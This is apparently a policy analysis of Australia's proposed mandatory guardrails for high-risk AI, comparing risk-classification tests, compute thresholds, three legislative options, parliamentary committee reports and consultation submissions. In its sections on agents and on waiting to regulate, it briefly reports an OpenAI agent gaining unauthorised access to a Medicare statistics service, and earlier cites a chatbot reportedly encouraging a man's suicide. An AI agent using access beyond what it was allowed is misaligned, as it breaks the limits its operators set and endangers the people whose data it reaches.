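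Principle (f) is the hardest to apply because it covers both the likelihood of harm and the number of people affected without explaining how to combine them. Suppose the chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one of every 50,000. One assessor could correctly report a 0.002% risk per conversation, which sounds negligible, while another could correctly report 24 dangerous answers a year. Mallesons similarly said it was unclear how far the test would capture severe but improbable harms, or mild but probable ones.

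Most assessors would probably still class this chatbot as high-risk. The chain could label its answers "general information only", but customers would foreseeably rely on them, so the test would still apply.

Better safeguards might take the chatbot out of the high-risk category. The effectiveness of safeguards is one of the suggested factors, so if the chatbot told anyone with chest pain to call an ambulance, the chain could argue that the remaining risk was low. If that argument succeeded, the guardrails would no longer apply, including the duties to test and monitor the chatbot. The chain could later weaken the safeguard, and it would be responsible for noticing that the chatbot had become high-risk again. The department could have avoided this problem by having organisations judge the risk before counting any safeguards.

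It is also unclear which chatbots have health effects that a company should foresee. As an example of harm from a "seemingly benign" system, the department cited a news report about a Belgian man who reportedly killed himself in 2023 after a chatbot encouraged him to "sacrifice" himself to stop climate change. On that view, principle (b) could apply to chatbots that are not sold for health advice.

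### Open principles or a fixed list

The European Union had adopted a list of high-risk uses, and Canada was considering one. The department proposed principles, mainly because they were flexible, but asked whether people would prefer a list. It could write specific uses into an Act, or keep the principles and put examples in guidance.

A list makes it quicker to tell whether a system is high-risk. Both foreign lists included recruitment, so a vendor of hiring software would know its product was high-risk before writing any code. Neither included spam filters, so the hospital network wouldn't have to assess its own.

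Principles take more time to apply. Mallesons said organisations would have to assess every AI system they used, including those for internal processes. If the hospital network had 80 systems and spent half a day on each, it would spend 40 working days on assessments before it started on any guardrail. A large hospital network could probably spare that time, but a small business might guess which of its systems were high-risk instead of assessing them.

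Self-classification also leaves the decision to the organisation that would have to pay for the extra checks. Despite warnings in 2023 that companies would underestimate their own risks, the 2024 proposal described no step for a regulator to confirm a classification, so a mistaken "low-risk" classification might go unnoticed until someone was hurt.

A list can include harmless uses in a risky field, such as software that corrects the spelling in job advertisements. The European law has exceptions for narrow procedural tasks and some preparatory ones, and the department thought Australia might need something similar. But applying exceptions again requires judgement, because the vendor's assessor would argue that ranking applicants only prepares for a human decision.

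The more serious problem is that a list leaves things out. Canada and the European Union drew up their lists within a few years of each other, and each omitted uses that the other considered risky. According to the department's comparison, Canada's draft list covered the moderation of online content but not education, critical infrastructure or border control, while the European list did the opposite. The pharmacy's chatbot would probably have come under Canada's entry for health care, unless it counted as a medical device. It might not have been covered by the European list, where the entries that mention health were mostly about eligibility for services, insurance and emergency calls.

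Principles can cover a new use without an amendment, but they rely on organisations to recognise the risk themselves. Canada's amended bill offered a compromise, a list of categories that the government could add to or remove from after considering the risk to people's rights. A similar approach seems better than either a list or principles alone, because the list would settle common cases such as hiring and the principles would guide what to add. The government would still have to keep the list up to date, and vendors of unlisted products would have no obligations until it did.

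### Which general-purpose models to cover

The department adapted its definition of a general-purpose AI model from Canada's draft law. A model qualifies if it is "capable of being used, or capable of being adapted for use" in many ways, whether directly or as part of another system. The definition sets no minimum size or level of ability.

The proposals paper was inconsistent about which general-purpose AI models the guardrails would cover. An early passage limited the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, but a later one proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models. The paper then sought views on whether they should apply to all of them. Mallesons noticed the discrepancy and argued that the proposal was unlikely to work as drafted, partly because the definition would capture every general-purpose language model and every image or video generator.

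The case for covering all of them is reasonable. The department argued that by the time anyone can foresee a harm from such a model, it may be too late to prevent it. Full coverage also leaves developers no gap to exploit. Whichever model the hospital's vendor chose, it could count on the overseas company to provide information about risks, provided Australian law could reach that company.

The drawback is that the guardrails would apply to a lot of harmless software. If a company built a low-risk spam filter on a small language model, the model would still be classed as high-risk. If a technician retrained a small, freely available model to sort the hospital network's email, the network would become a developer. It might then have to test the model for dangerous capabilities, a duty the department had designed with much more powerful models in mind. The department recognised part of this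 problem and asked how far a deployer should be able to adapt a model before becoming a developer, and whether some models should face only a subset of the guardrails.

The usual alternative is a computing threshold, based on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The department mentioned 10^25 and 10^26 as possible thresholds, and Newcomb and colleagues attributed the lower figure to the European Union and the higher one to the United States. The department's glossary confusingly defines "FLOPS" as operations *per second*, which measures a computer's speed, whereas the thresholds refer to a total. A cluster of computers that performed 10^18 operations per second would reach 10^25 in about 116 days and 10^26 in a little over three years.

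A threshold like this is practical because a developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross it. The technician's email sorter would fall far below it. The department also considered computing power a significant predictor of a model's risk.

But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If efficiency doubled every year (a hypothetical rate), a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 would need only 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. An equally dangerous model would then fall below the American threshold, and by 2028 it would fall below the European one too. Cheaper hardware causes the opposite error, because developers well behind the leaders can afford to train unremarkable models that cross the threshold. The government would have to keep revising the number, and might have reasons to lower it and raise it at the same time.

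### How the tests fit the models of 2026

The department wrote in 2024 that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight, were "limited or in the early stages". That description was out of date within two years. White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June 2026.

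The broad definition would have covered the model behind that agent whatever its size, whereas a computing threshold would have covered it only if its training had used enough computing power. An agent's risk also depends heavily on which systems it can reach, what tools it has and how long it runs unsupervised. A company can change all of these after training without adding to the total that the threshold measures. So the broad definition has proved better, at least on coverage. Whether the guardrails would have prevented the intrusion depends on how well OpenAI would have tested the agent and how closely anyone would have checked.

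The use-based test is also hard to apply to agents. If the hospital network gave one agent access to its email, rosters and job applications, the agent might both filter spam and rank applicants for nursing jobs. Its intended use would depend on what staff asked it to do. The network could classify each task separately, but it would have to do so before it knew what the tasks were. It could instead treat the whole agent as high-risk, but then the test would no longer separate risky uses from safe ones.

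Neither test became law, but in November 2026 the government announced a version of the narrower approach to general-purpose models. It applies to frontier AI companies, which the government defines as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). This relative definition doesn't go out of date the way a fixed number does. But a company near the front can't tell from those words alone whether it is covered, and a model could drop out of the definition when competitors overtake it, even though it could still cause just as much harm.

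## Three ways to make the guardrails law

Calling the hospital network's ranking tool high-risk would have had no legal effect until Parliament passed a law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out three options for legislating the same ten guardrails. It did not formally choose one, but it assessed the third most favourably.

| | Option 1: sector by sector | Option 2: framework law | Option 3: AI Act |
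|---|---|---|---|
| What Parliament would pass | Amendments to each relevant law | One law containing the definitions and guardrails, plus amendments to other laws that refer to it | One law containing definitions and enforceable duties |
| Who would enforce it | Existing regulators | Existing regulators | An AI regulator, working alongside existing ones |
| Penalties | Whatever each law provides | Whatever each law provides | Not specified |

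### Amending laws sector by sector

Under option 1, each federal agency would review the laws it administers and add whichever guardrails were missing. Regulators could then publish guidance for the businesses they supervise.

Online safety law shows how this might work. In September 2023 the eSafety Commissioner, who regulates harmful online material, registered an industry code for search engines after asking for changes to cover generative AI. The code became enforceable six months later. Among other things, it requires search engines with AI features to take steps to avoid returning child sexual abuse material. An existing regulator can therefore impose binding rules on AI fairly quickly when its law already gives it suitable powers. But this code covers only search engines, and its AI duties mainly concern the worst illegal material, so it would not apply to a biased hiring tool.

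For the hiring tool, Parliament might add a testing duty to the Fair Work Act, the main federal employment law. That duty would fit the hospital network, which is an employer, better than the vendor or the overseas company. The department saw this as a general problem because many existing laws place obligations on deployers rather than developers.

The department also wrote that option 1 could introduce checks before sale only where existing law allowed them, as it does for medical devices. This is a little odd, since Parliament can amend a law to create new powers. The department presumably meant that option 1 would not include such amendments, and it conceded that further legislation might be necessary.

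Gaps could also arise because a regulator had other priorities or lacked technical staff. Duplication would depend on how many sectors a company worked in. A company in one sector would deal with a regulator it already knew, but one that sold ranking software in three sectors, including housing and banking, might face three definitions of high-risk AI and have to keep three sets of records.

The department gave no timetable for any option. Under option 1, the first amendments could come early because no agency would have to wait for the others. Full coverage would probably take longer than under the other two options, since many of the laws would need their own consultation and bill.

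### A framework law

Under option 2, Parliament would write the definitions and guardrails once, in a framework law, but they would bind companies only after another law referred to them. The department's example was the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which contains standard powers of monitoring, investigation and enforcement for use under other Acts. If Parliament passed the framework but never connected it to employment or discrimination law, the hospital network could keep using its hiring tool untested. A regulator could mention the guardrails in its guidance, but that would not make them binding.

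The advantage is consistency, because the vendor would learn one definition for employers, landlords and banks, and the government could update it in one place. But agencies could still depart from the framework for "compelling policy reasons", and each regulator would keep its existing powers and penalties, so the same failure to test might bring a large fine in one sector and a warning in another. Developers might also escape the guardrails, for the same reason as under option 1.

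Option 2 needs at least two steps, the framework and then the amendments. The government could save time by preparing some of the amendments alongside the framework, but several ministers would have to agree to change their laws at about the same time. A government might also pass the framework, announce that it had regulated AI, and then be slow to pass the amendments.

### A single AI Act

Option 3 would place duties directly on developers and deployers across the economy. Only this option would clearly give the vendor and the overseas company duties of their own, whatever sector their customers were in.

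The main weakness of an AI Act is that it could overlap with existing laws. The maker of AI diagnostic software already has to satisfy the medical devices regulator, and an AI Act might make it prove the same things again to another body. The department borrowed a solution from Canada's draft law, which was to treat the Act as a baseline. Where a sector's own law met or exceeded the baseline, that law would take precedence. Officials would first map existing duties to find the overlaps, and agencies and regulators could then agree on exemptions.

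Those exemptions might be hard to define. Suppose medical device law covered accuracy thoroughly but, unlike guardrail 7, gave patients no way to challenge a result. Exempting the devices completely would leave patients unable to challenge results, while exempting them only from the overlapping duties would make their makers answer to two regulators.

An AI Act would need one main bill instead of many, which the department counted as an advantage. But the bill would be large, and the government would have to find or set up a regulator, so the first duties might well take effect later than under option 1.

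The department left open whether that regulator would be a new body or an existing one with more powers. It also proposed no maximum fine and did not say whether breaches could be crimes, although Canada's draft law included criminal offences. The size of the fine would strongly affect whether vendors had a financial reason to comply. If a proper bias test cost A$50,000 and the regulator caught one in 20 vendors that skipped it, the fine would have to exceed A$1 million before skipping the test cost more, on average, than doing it.

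### Who would check a system, and when

Under any of the options, guardrail 10 would require a conformity assessment before a high-risk system went on the market. The assessor would rely on the organisation's records and its documented accountability process. If the system passed, the organisation would receive a certificate it could show the public. An assessor working from records should notice if a vendor never tested its tool, but might miss poor testing.

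The Department of Industry, Science and Resources suggested that the assessor could be the developer, a third party, or a government body or regulator. Who does the assessing might change over time, because Australia might not have enough qualified assessors at first. Self-assessment would be the quickest to introduce, but vendors would be certifying their own products. An outside assessor would be more credible but probably more expensive, and could cause delays if hundreds of vendors needed certificates in the same year.

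Organisations would have to repeat the assessment "periodically", with no interval specified. They would also need a new one if a deployer retrained the system, or if changes to it significantly affected compliance. It isn't clear whether all retraining would count or only retraining with significant effects. If all retraining counted, a hospital network that retrained its tool every month would need 12 extra assessments a year. If only significant effects counted, it might need none, but it would have to test the tool after each retraining to find out.

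Changes further up the supply chain are harder to handle. If the overseas company updated its general-purpose model, the tool might rank applicants differently even though neither the vendor nor the hospital network had changed it. The vendor would need a new assessment if the change was significant, but might not know about it unless the overseas company told them.

### The Senate committee's choice

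A Senate committee set up in March 2024 to examine the adoption of AI was still working when the proposals came out. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024), published that November, made 13 recommendations. The first was a dedicated law for high-risk AI, in line with option 3.

The committee explained its choice in the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, the report's second chapter. It rejected option 1 largely because, as the department had argued, separate reforms would deepen the inconsistencies between sectors. It saw merit in the other two options, and accepted that some laws, such as those on work health and safety, would need amending anyway. It preferred an AI Act because some rights might "fall through the cracks" if the government reformed one area at a time, and because Parliament would otherwise have to keep updating many laws as the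 technology changed. It acknowledged that an AI Act could create duplication and advised the government to minimise it, but did not explain how.

The point about refreshing laws is a good argument against option 1 but a weaker one against option 2, which also keeps the definitions in one place. The department's point about reaching developers is a better reason to choose option 3 over option 2. The committee also argued that an AI Act would fit the approaches, or intended approaches, of the European Union, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its own chapter partly weakens this argument, since it describes the American executive order then in force as focused on guidelines rather than European-style enforcement. The British government had only announced that it intended to introduce a bill.

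The committee wanted high-risk AI defined by principles, supplemented by a non-exhaustive list of examples that included general-purpose models. Its reasons for including these models were mostly about the companies that make them. Google, Amazon and Meta had given evidence, and the committee found them evasive. When it asked which of 28 Google products had supplied user data for training, Google replied that it trained only on publicly available data and referred to its privacy policy. Meta did not say whether it had used private messages from Messenger and WhatsApp. The committee also cited a Stanford University transparency index, which in May 2024 scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 49 out of 100, Google's Gemini at 47 and Amazon's Titan at 41.

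This is good evidence that the companies disclose too little, which supports a duty of transparency. It is weaker evidence that every general-purpose model is high-risk, because a company can be secretive about a model that isn't dangerous. The committee dismissed complaints about the burden, arguing that firms able to develop such models can afford to comply. That is true of Google, but perhaps not of small developers, which the recommendation could also cover because it sets no minimum size.

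### The dissent and the call to go faster

Senators McGrath and Reynolds, from the Coalition, which was then in opposition, took a different view in *Dissenting report*. They wanted an AI Act only as a "last resort", to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They argued mainly that productivity growth was already nearly stagnant and that an AI Act would "invariably" make it worse for private companies, though they did not estimate by how much.

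They also called the list of high-risk uses redundant, because robust enough principles would already cover everything on it. That is correct in theory, but a list would still save vendors and the regulator time on common cases such as hiring.

The two senators also opposed a recommendation that the definition of high-risk AI clearly include AI that affects people's rights at work. They objected that not every use of AI at work is high-risk, and that treating it that way would add red tape or weaken the rules for systems that really are. The objection is reasonable, but the committee's wording covers only AI that affects people's rights, which would leave out a recruiter using AI to tidy up an email.

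McGrath and Reynolds also attacked the government for doing "absolutely nothing" in the ten months since it had admitted that existing laws were inadequate. They overlooked the voluntary standard and the proposals paper, both published in that time, although no binding rule had followed. Their criticism is also in tension with their preference for amending existing laws first, which could well be the slowest way to cover the whole economy.

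In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, Pocock (2024), an independent, supported all the committee's recommendations but wanted some to go "further, faster", with a bill on the guardrails in the next sitting period. He pointed out that consultation had closed in early October and that Parliament was entering its last sitting week of the year, possibly of the term. His timetable would have been very tight, because the government had not yet chosen between the three options or decided who would enforce the law.

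He also asked for a national AI safety centre in the next budget. Greg Sadler of the Good Ancestors Project, an advocacy group, had told the committee that the National AI Centre's job of promoting adoption competed with safety, and that a separate institute should study the risks of frontier AI. The government announced its AI Safety Institute a year later. It did not introduce the bill, and its eventual reply to the committee relied on existing law (Australian Government, 2026).

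### The House committee and decisions about workers

In February 2025 the House of Representatives committee on employment, education and training tabled *The Future of Work* (Parliament of Australia, 2025). The committee asked the government to adopt the mandatory guardrails and to classify AI used for "employment related purposes", including recruitment, pay, promotion and dismissal, as high-risk. Unions welcomed the report and business groups attacked it, according to InnovationAus' *Committee calls for sweeping changes to workplace AI rules*.

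This would have settled the argument about whether the hospital network's tool "determines" who gets a job, because any recruitment tool would qualify. But the category includes "remuneration", so it might also have covered harmless software such as the department's payroll-form example. The Coalition senators' worry about red tape applies more strongly here than to the Senate committee's narrower wording.

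The House committee did not name any of the three options in its recommendations. It combined the guardrails with amendments to particular laws, including several to the Fair Work Act:

- Organisations would have to tell current and prospective workers that they use AI or automated decision-making.
- Workers would gain a legal right to an explanation, based on the European model.
- Employers could not let AI make a final decision without any human oversight.

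The nurse would benefit from the first and probably from the second. The third might not help her, because recruiters at the hospital network do make the final decisions, even though they don't read her application. The committee also wanted regular, mandatory and independent audits for algorithmic bias, and so was firmer than the department about who should check a system.

It also asked for more industry representatives on the AI Expert Group, but the group's term had ended the year before.

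### Which objections depend on the option

McGrath and Reynolds directed the productivity objection at an AI Act, but it applies to any binding duty. A bias test costs the vendor about the same whether the Fair Work Act or an AI Act requires it. Amending existing laws would be much cheaper for companies only if the amendments required less, or if dealing with regulators they already knew saved them a lot.

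Every option would also be affected by the shortage of assessors and the difficulty of enforcing Australian rules against foreign developers. The Kingston AI Group, made up of Australian AI academics, raised the enforcement problem with the Senate committee, noting that the industry is largely based overseas. It preferred an audit body that would hold companies to their own statements about their products. An AI Act could impose a duty on the overseas company, but a regulator would struggle to collect a fine from a firm with no staff or assets in Australia. It would probably have more success with the vendor.

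A definition that is too broad would do the most damage under option 3, because it would apply to every sector. Under option 2, it would affect each law that referred to the framework. Under option 1, a mistake would affect only one sector, but agencies would have more chances to make one.

Duplication is the strongest objection specific to an AI Act, at least for companies in heavily regulated sectors. Option 1 could create more duplication for companies that sell to several sectors. Which option would create more overall depends partly on how many companies of each kind there are, and the department's analysis gave no figures.

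The objection about gaps applies mainly to options 1 and 2, and it matters most in fields such as hiring that have no existing check before sale. A patient whose diagnosis depends on an AI medical device would have some protection before the device was used under any of the three options. The nurse would depend much more on Parliament choosing option 3.

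## What industry, unions and civil society told the government

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources took comments on the mandatory guardrails proposal from 5 September to 4 October 2024, a little over four weeks, compared with more than nine for the 2023 consultation. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, a note on its submission, the AI safety group Good Ancestors complained that the shorter period left no time to coordinate the views of other Australians. The deadline was not strict, though, since the Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) is dated 9 October.

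On 16 October Ed Husic, then the minister, said he had received 300 submissions and would publish 256 that day (Swan 2024, *Time-Consuming and Costly*). Ornelas and colleagues counted 275 online by 17 October. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* page gives the final figure as "over 300", most of them public, but doesn't summarise their arguments.

Husic said support for regulating high-risk AI was overwhelming but people were divided about how to do it, which is a fair summary. Technology lobbyists and consumer advocates both endorsed risk-based rules but disagreed about which systems the rules should cover and who should enforce them.

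The arguments in the submissions are more useful than the number on each side, which is a poor guide to public opinion. A trade association that claims to represent most of the technology workforce counts once, and so does a person writing at home. Atlassian's opposition to an AI Act could count twice, because the company also belongs to the Tech Council of Australia, which opposed one too. Some submissions are hard to count at all. In its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024), the Human Technology Institute, a research institute at the University of Technology Sydney, took no view on whether the government had the right overall mix of reforms. It assumed the guardrails were coming and suggested improvements, which a hasty reader would probably record as support. People who have never heard of a consultation don't write to it, so a survey with quotas for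 age and region is a better measure of what the public wants.

### Whether the duties should bind anyone

The Productivity Commission, a government body, made the most thorough case against new duties. Its *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) argued that regulators should compare an AI system with whatever would happen without it. For example, they would judge a self-driving car against a competent, licensed human driver, because people would still die on the roads without self-driving cars. In a remote town short of medical staff, the alternative to an imperfect diagnostic tool may be no specialist help.

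The commission proposed regulating in steps. The government would first check whether existing law dealt with a risk, then clarify or amend that law if it fell short, and write new rules only if their benefits exceeded their costs. The commission thought that competition and concern for reputation might control some risks without new law. Negligence or consumer law might be enough where a harm was reversible and could be compensated with money.

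The comparison applies well to the hospital network's hiring tool. Suppose recruiters working by hand shortlisted women at 80% of the rate of equally qualified men, and the tool shortlisted them at 90%. Removing the tool would make things worse for women. But the network would only know this if somebody had tested the tool, as guardrail 4 would have required. So the argument supports a realistic pass mark more than it supports having no duty to test.

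The reliance on compensation is weaker. In *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), the Australian Human Rights Commission used hiring as its main example and warned that when nobody can see how an AI system reached a decision, a rejected applicant may face an "unattainable burden of proof" under employment or discrimination law. Money might make up for the nurse's loss, but she would first have to prove it. Angus, Bailo, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024), from the ADM+S Centre, agreed with the government that existing law does too little to prevent harm. The Law Council of Australia also thought that current law might not adequately remedy some of the harms.

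In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the corporate regulator, ASIC, also supported duties that apply before harm occurs, partly because of risks that arise while a system is being developed. Its position complicates the Productivity Commission's plan, which depends on regulators like ASIC managing with existing laws.

Industry was less hostile to binding rules than later history might suggest. In its *TCA Summary*, a September 2024 briefing for members, the Tech Council of Australia supported the release of both the voluntary standard and the proposals paper, calling them "crucial steps". AusPayNet's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) expressed the payments industry's general support for the risk-based framework. The Australian Institute of Company Directors agreed in a summary of its submission (AICD, 2024) that AI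 carries unique risks that need careful management.

This support came with conditions. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) backed "clear, risk-based regulations" but called for a framework of principles and outcomes "rather than explicit legislation", with technical standards supplying the details. It isn't clear what would compel vendors to follow those standards, so the framework could require very little of the association's members.

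### Where to draw the line around high-risk AI

The Australian Information Industry Association pointed out that the proposals paper did not make clear whether one, several or all of the six principles had to apply for a system to count as high-risk. If one was enough, the association argued, the broad principles on human rights and on the economy and society would catch many low-risk systems. Like the law firm Mallesons, it also complained that the principle on severity gave no way to measure severity.

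Its solution was a much higher bar. A system would be high-risk only where there was "a clear and imminent threat of harm", and a short list of examples would make this concrete. The association offered four:

- manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities
- social scoring that denies people services
- predicting that individuals will commit crimes purely from profiling them
- using emotion recognition to punish workers or students.

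The European Union bans most of these practices. If they marked the boundary of high-risk AI, the guardrails would mainly apply to things that few respectable companies want to do. They would not cover the hiring tool, because missing out on an interview is a serious harm but not an imminent threat in the ordinary sense. The association was not entirely consistent, since it also wrote that the list should cover clear risks to human rights and privacy, which are rarely imminent either.

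The Australian Human Rights Commission agreed that businesses needed examples of high-risk uses, but wanted the list to be non-exhaustive and to include hiring, promotion and dismissal. This would give vendors of hiring software the certainty that industry was asking for, but it would also class their products as high-risk, which they had hoped to avoid.

The Human Technology Institute proposed a matrix in which an assessor weighs several factors together. The matrix would have tied "harm" to the human rights already listed in a 2011 federal Act, so that courts and companies could draw on decades of decisions interpreting them. It also counted the likelihood of public benefits, which partly addresses the Productivity Commission's complaint about ignoring what AI improves. But counting benefits makes self-assessment easier to abuse, because vendors usually rate the benefits of their own products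 highly.

Both the institute and the industry association wanted a way to have disputed classifications reviewed. The association had in mind developers who disagreed with a listing, while the institute would have let developers and deployers ask an independent authority to review their own assessments. Either process would help a careful company but wouldn't catch a vendor that wrongly decided its tool was low-risk and never asked for a review, though the institute also wanted the minister to have the power to declare particular systems high-risk or prohibited.

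Organisations did not divide in their usual way over whether to use principles or a list. The consumer organisation CHOICE favoured principles in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) because they were more likely to capture future uses. The Productivity Commission also favoured principles, but because they would help the government look for gaps in existing law and keep any new rules technology-neutral. Per Capita, a think tank that supported an AI Act, asked for a list in its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024).

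Several groups wanted outright bans. CHOICE and the Australian Human Rights Commission both named social scoring. CHOICE also wanted to prohibit facial recognition, while the Human Rights Commission wanted a moratorium on its use in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects until Parliament passed a specific law. The Productivity Commission objected to banning general-purpose technologies because a ban removes their benefits along with the harm. That is a good argument against banning a whole technology, but it is weaker against a ban on social scoring, which is one use of technology.

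The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, proposed the broadest definition of high-risk AI. It argued that any AI system affecting people's work or working conditions is "by its nature high risk". The Minerals Council of Australia's *Proposals to use artificial intelligence as a pretext to expand union control* (2025) quotes this passage to attack it. The mining lobby objected that the definition ignores how much risk a system poses. This objection is fair, because even payroll software would presumably qualify.

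The council went further and claimed that businesses would need a union's permission to introduce new technology. It pointed out that employers now have to consult only after making a "definite decision" on a major change likely to affect employees significantly. The ACTU wanted them to consult earlier, an argument it had lost in a test case in 1984. Earlier consultation would not in itself give unions a veto, but by the council's account the ACTU's policy also included a right to refuse AI in some situations on public interest grounds, so the council's worry had some basis.

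Consulting staff earlier makes their concerns easier to act on. Once the hospital network has signed a contract for the hiring tool, a recruiter who points out that it will penalise carers is asking management to reverse a decision and perhaps lose money. Before then, management could act on the same comment with little difficulty or expense. This would justify consulting staff about tools that could seriously affect them, but the ACTU asked for broader consultation.

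### Whether to cover every general-purpose model

The Australian Information Industry Association opposed treating every general-purpose AI model as high-risk. It cited customer service chatbots and small language models in non-critical software as counterexamples, and argued that a test based on how AI is used would still catch the dangerous cases. The Productivity Commission wanted the government to wait. In its view, rules written for hypothetical harms would either miss the real harms, because nobody yet knew what those were, or restrict so much that they did more harm than good.

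CHOICE wanted all such models classed as high-risk "at minimum", and suggested that some uses might be bad enough to prohibit. It stressed that people adapt AI systems in ways their makers do not foresee, so meeting the minimum requirements once would not ensure that a system stayed safe. The department gave essentially the same reason for covering the models, and the argument is strongest for the most capable ones.

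Others who wanted strong regulation did not support blanket coverage. Angus and colleagues wanted the government to decide which general-purpose systems were high-risk and to keep that decision current, which implies that some would not be. Good Ancestors argued in *Mandatory Guardrails* that a single set of guardrails for all models and all companies would regulate too much, too little, or both at once. The ten guardrails could easily do both, since they might be excessive for a small model that sorts email and still be too general to address a frontier model that can break into computer networks.

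The Reserve Bank of Australia made no recommendations in its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, but it raised concerns about how the proposal paper explained general-purpose AI and asked for clarification.

Events have tested the Productivity Commission's position more directly than the others. Waiting works if the first serious harms are small and the government can respond before larger ones follow. After an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare-linked data portal in June 2026, the government took until November to announce mandatory safeguards, and legislation was still to come. The main drawback of waiting is the delay between a harm and a binding rule, which in this case has been longer than half a year.

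### How to divide duties between developers and deployers

There was more agreement on who should bear the duties than on most questions. The Productivity Commission wrote that parties should answer for risks they can effectively manage. Users have little control over the quality of the technology, but they strongly influence where it is used and with what safeguards. The department had wanted to assign the duties in much the same way.

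The Australian Information Industry Association doubted that the definitions would work as intended. It argued that "deployer" was broad enough to include ordinary users, and that a deployer whose outputs were used to train a model further might also become a developer. In the hospital case, the network might send its recruiters' decisions to the vendor each month to improve the rankings. On the association's reading, the network could then owe a developer's duties for a system it could not redesign. The association suggested mapping real supply chains first, and relying on contracts and procurement in the meantime.

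Contracts mainly help buyers who know which terms to ask for, and few organisations in Fifth Quadrant's 2024 survey had checked their vendors' claims. CHOICE wanted binding duties along the whole supply chain because, in its view, technology firms "should not be trusted to self-regulate responsibly". It also wanted organisations to consider explicitly when a system had become too risky to keep running, not just how to reduce the risk.

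The Human Technology Institute proposed that whoever is responsible for making a decision with AI should be presumed legally liable for the decision's impact, unless they can rebut the presumption. The nurse could then bring a claim against the network, which decided not to interview her, without first working out which organisation was to blame. It would be up to the network to recover its losses from the vendor.

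The institute also suggested a "piggy-back" provision modelled on Victoria's human rights charter. Someone who already had a legal claim, such as for discrimination, could add a breach of the guardrails to it, but could not sue over the breach alone. In return, companies would have to take only reasonable steps to comply, and those that could show good-faith compliance might face reduced liability. This is a sensible trade, though courts would have to be careful not to let good record-keeping excuse a bad tool.

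#### Training data and audits

Industry objected strongly to disclosing training data. The Australian Information Industry Association said guardrails 3 and 6 could force companies to reveal valuable trade secrets. It argued that deployers cannot tell from a model's training data how well it will perform a particular job, so it would be better to test the model's outputs.

Testing a tool's outputs is mostly the right way to find bias. The quickest way for the hospital network to discover that the tool disadvantages women is to compare how it ranks women and men. Information about the training data becomes useful afterwards, when somebody has to work out why. People also wanted disclosure because of concerns about permission to use data, which testing outputs can't resolve. Swan reported that the journalists' and artists' union, the MEAA, told the government that companies were already using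 generative AI to steal its members' work. CHOICE condemned businesses that scrape people's data without consent.

The association also opposed compulsory outside audits. It pointed out that AI auditors had no agreed professional standards and no body to enforce any, in Australia or elsewhere. The department had admitted much the same about assessors. The lack of standards is a convincing reason to phase audits in, but not to let vendors keep certifying their own hiring tools once qualified auditors exist. A requirement that starts in several years might also encourage people to train as auditors.

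#### Small businesses and affected people

Nearly everyone who discussed small businesses wanted to help them, but they disagreed about how. The Australian Information Industry Association asked for tax relief, funding for testing, and regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can test a system under real conditions before meeting every requirement. The Human Technology Institute wanted practical guidance and preference in government purchasing for companies that complied. The Productivity Commission thought small firms would gain most if Australia simply used international rules, because having to meet several sets of rules burdens them disproportionately.

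The institute wanted two further guardrails, one on retiring high-risk systems safely and one on engaging with the people they affect. The second was already in the voluntary standard. The Australian Human Rights Commission asked for a smaller change with a similar purpose. It wanted guardrail 7 to require organisations to give understandable information to people who want to challenge a decision. A technically complete explanation of the ranking model would not help the nurse if she couldn't understand it.

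### Which law to write

The three legal options divided people more clearly than anything else in the proposals paper. According to Swan, human rights organisations, media companies and many academic institutions supported an AI Act, while the four largest banks opposed it, as did technology companies such as Atlassian. The Australian Academy of Science's *AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) was among the submissions in favour of an Act.

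| Submission | Preferred option |
|---|---|
| Productivity Commission | Option 1 or 2; rules out option 3 |
| Australian Information Industry Association | A narrow option 2; opposes option 3 |
| Human Technology Institute | Option 2 or 3, with careful drafting |
| Australian Human Rights Commission | Option 3 |
| CHOICE | Option 3 |
| Angus and colleagues | Option 3 |
| Per Capita | Option 3 |
| Australian Academy of Science | Option 3 |

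The Productivity Commission argued that an AI Act would leave businesses facing years of legal uncertainty, however tightly Parliament drafted it. Courts have already tested the existing rules, but they would have to interpret the new Act's terms, and a ruling in a competition case might not transfer neatly to health care or company law. The department had worried that under option 1 some regulators would lack the money or skills to deal with AI. The commission replied that governments control regulators' budgets and could fix this without a new law.

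That reply is correct, but a government could also choose not to fund its regulators, and the nurse could do little about it. The uncertainty argument also applies to new duties added to existing laws. If Parliament added a testing requirement to the Fair Work Act, no court would have interpreted it yet.

The Tech Council of Australia was more concerned about the regulator than the Act. In the passages Swan quoted, it called a single AI regulator costly and slow to establish, and predicted that expertise would end up in one silo while other agencies stopped building their own. The risk is real, since a small country has a limited number of people who can examine an AI system. But that shortage could equally be a reason to put them in one place where every agency can consult them.

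The Australian Information Industry Association objected that option 3 singled out a technology, and asked whether Australia would next need a Quantum Act. But CHOICE's submission noted that Australia already has national laws for particular technologies and industries, including the Gene Technology Act 2000 and the Civil Aviation Act 1988. CHOICE also rejected the department's model for option 2, the Regulatory Powers Act. It argued that the Act consolidated enforcement powers that already existed in different laws, whereas many of the duties for AI don't exist yet.

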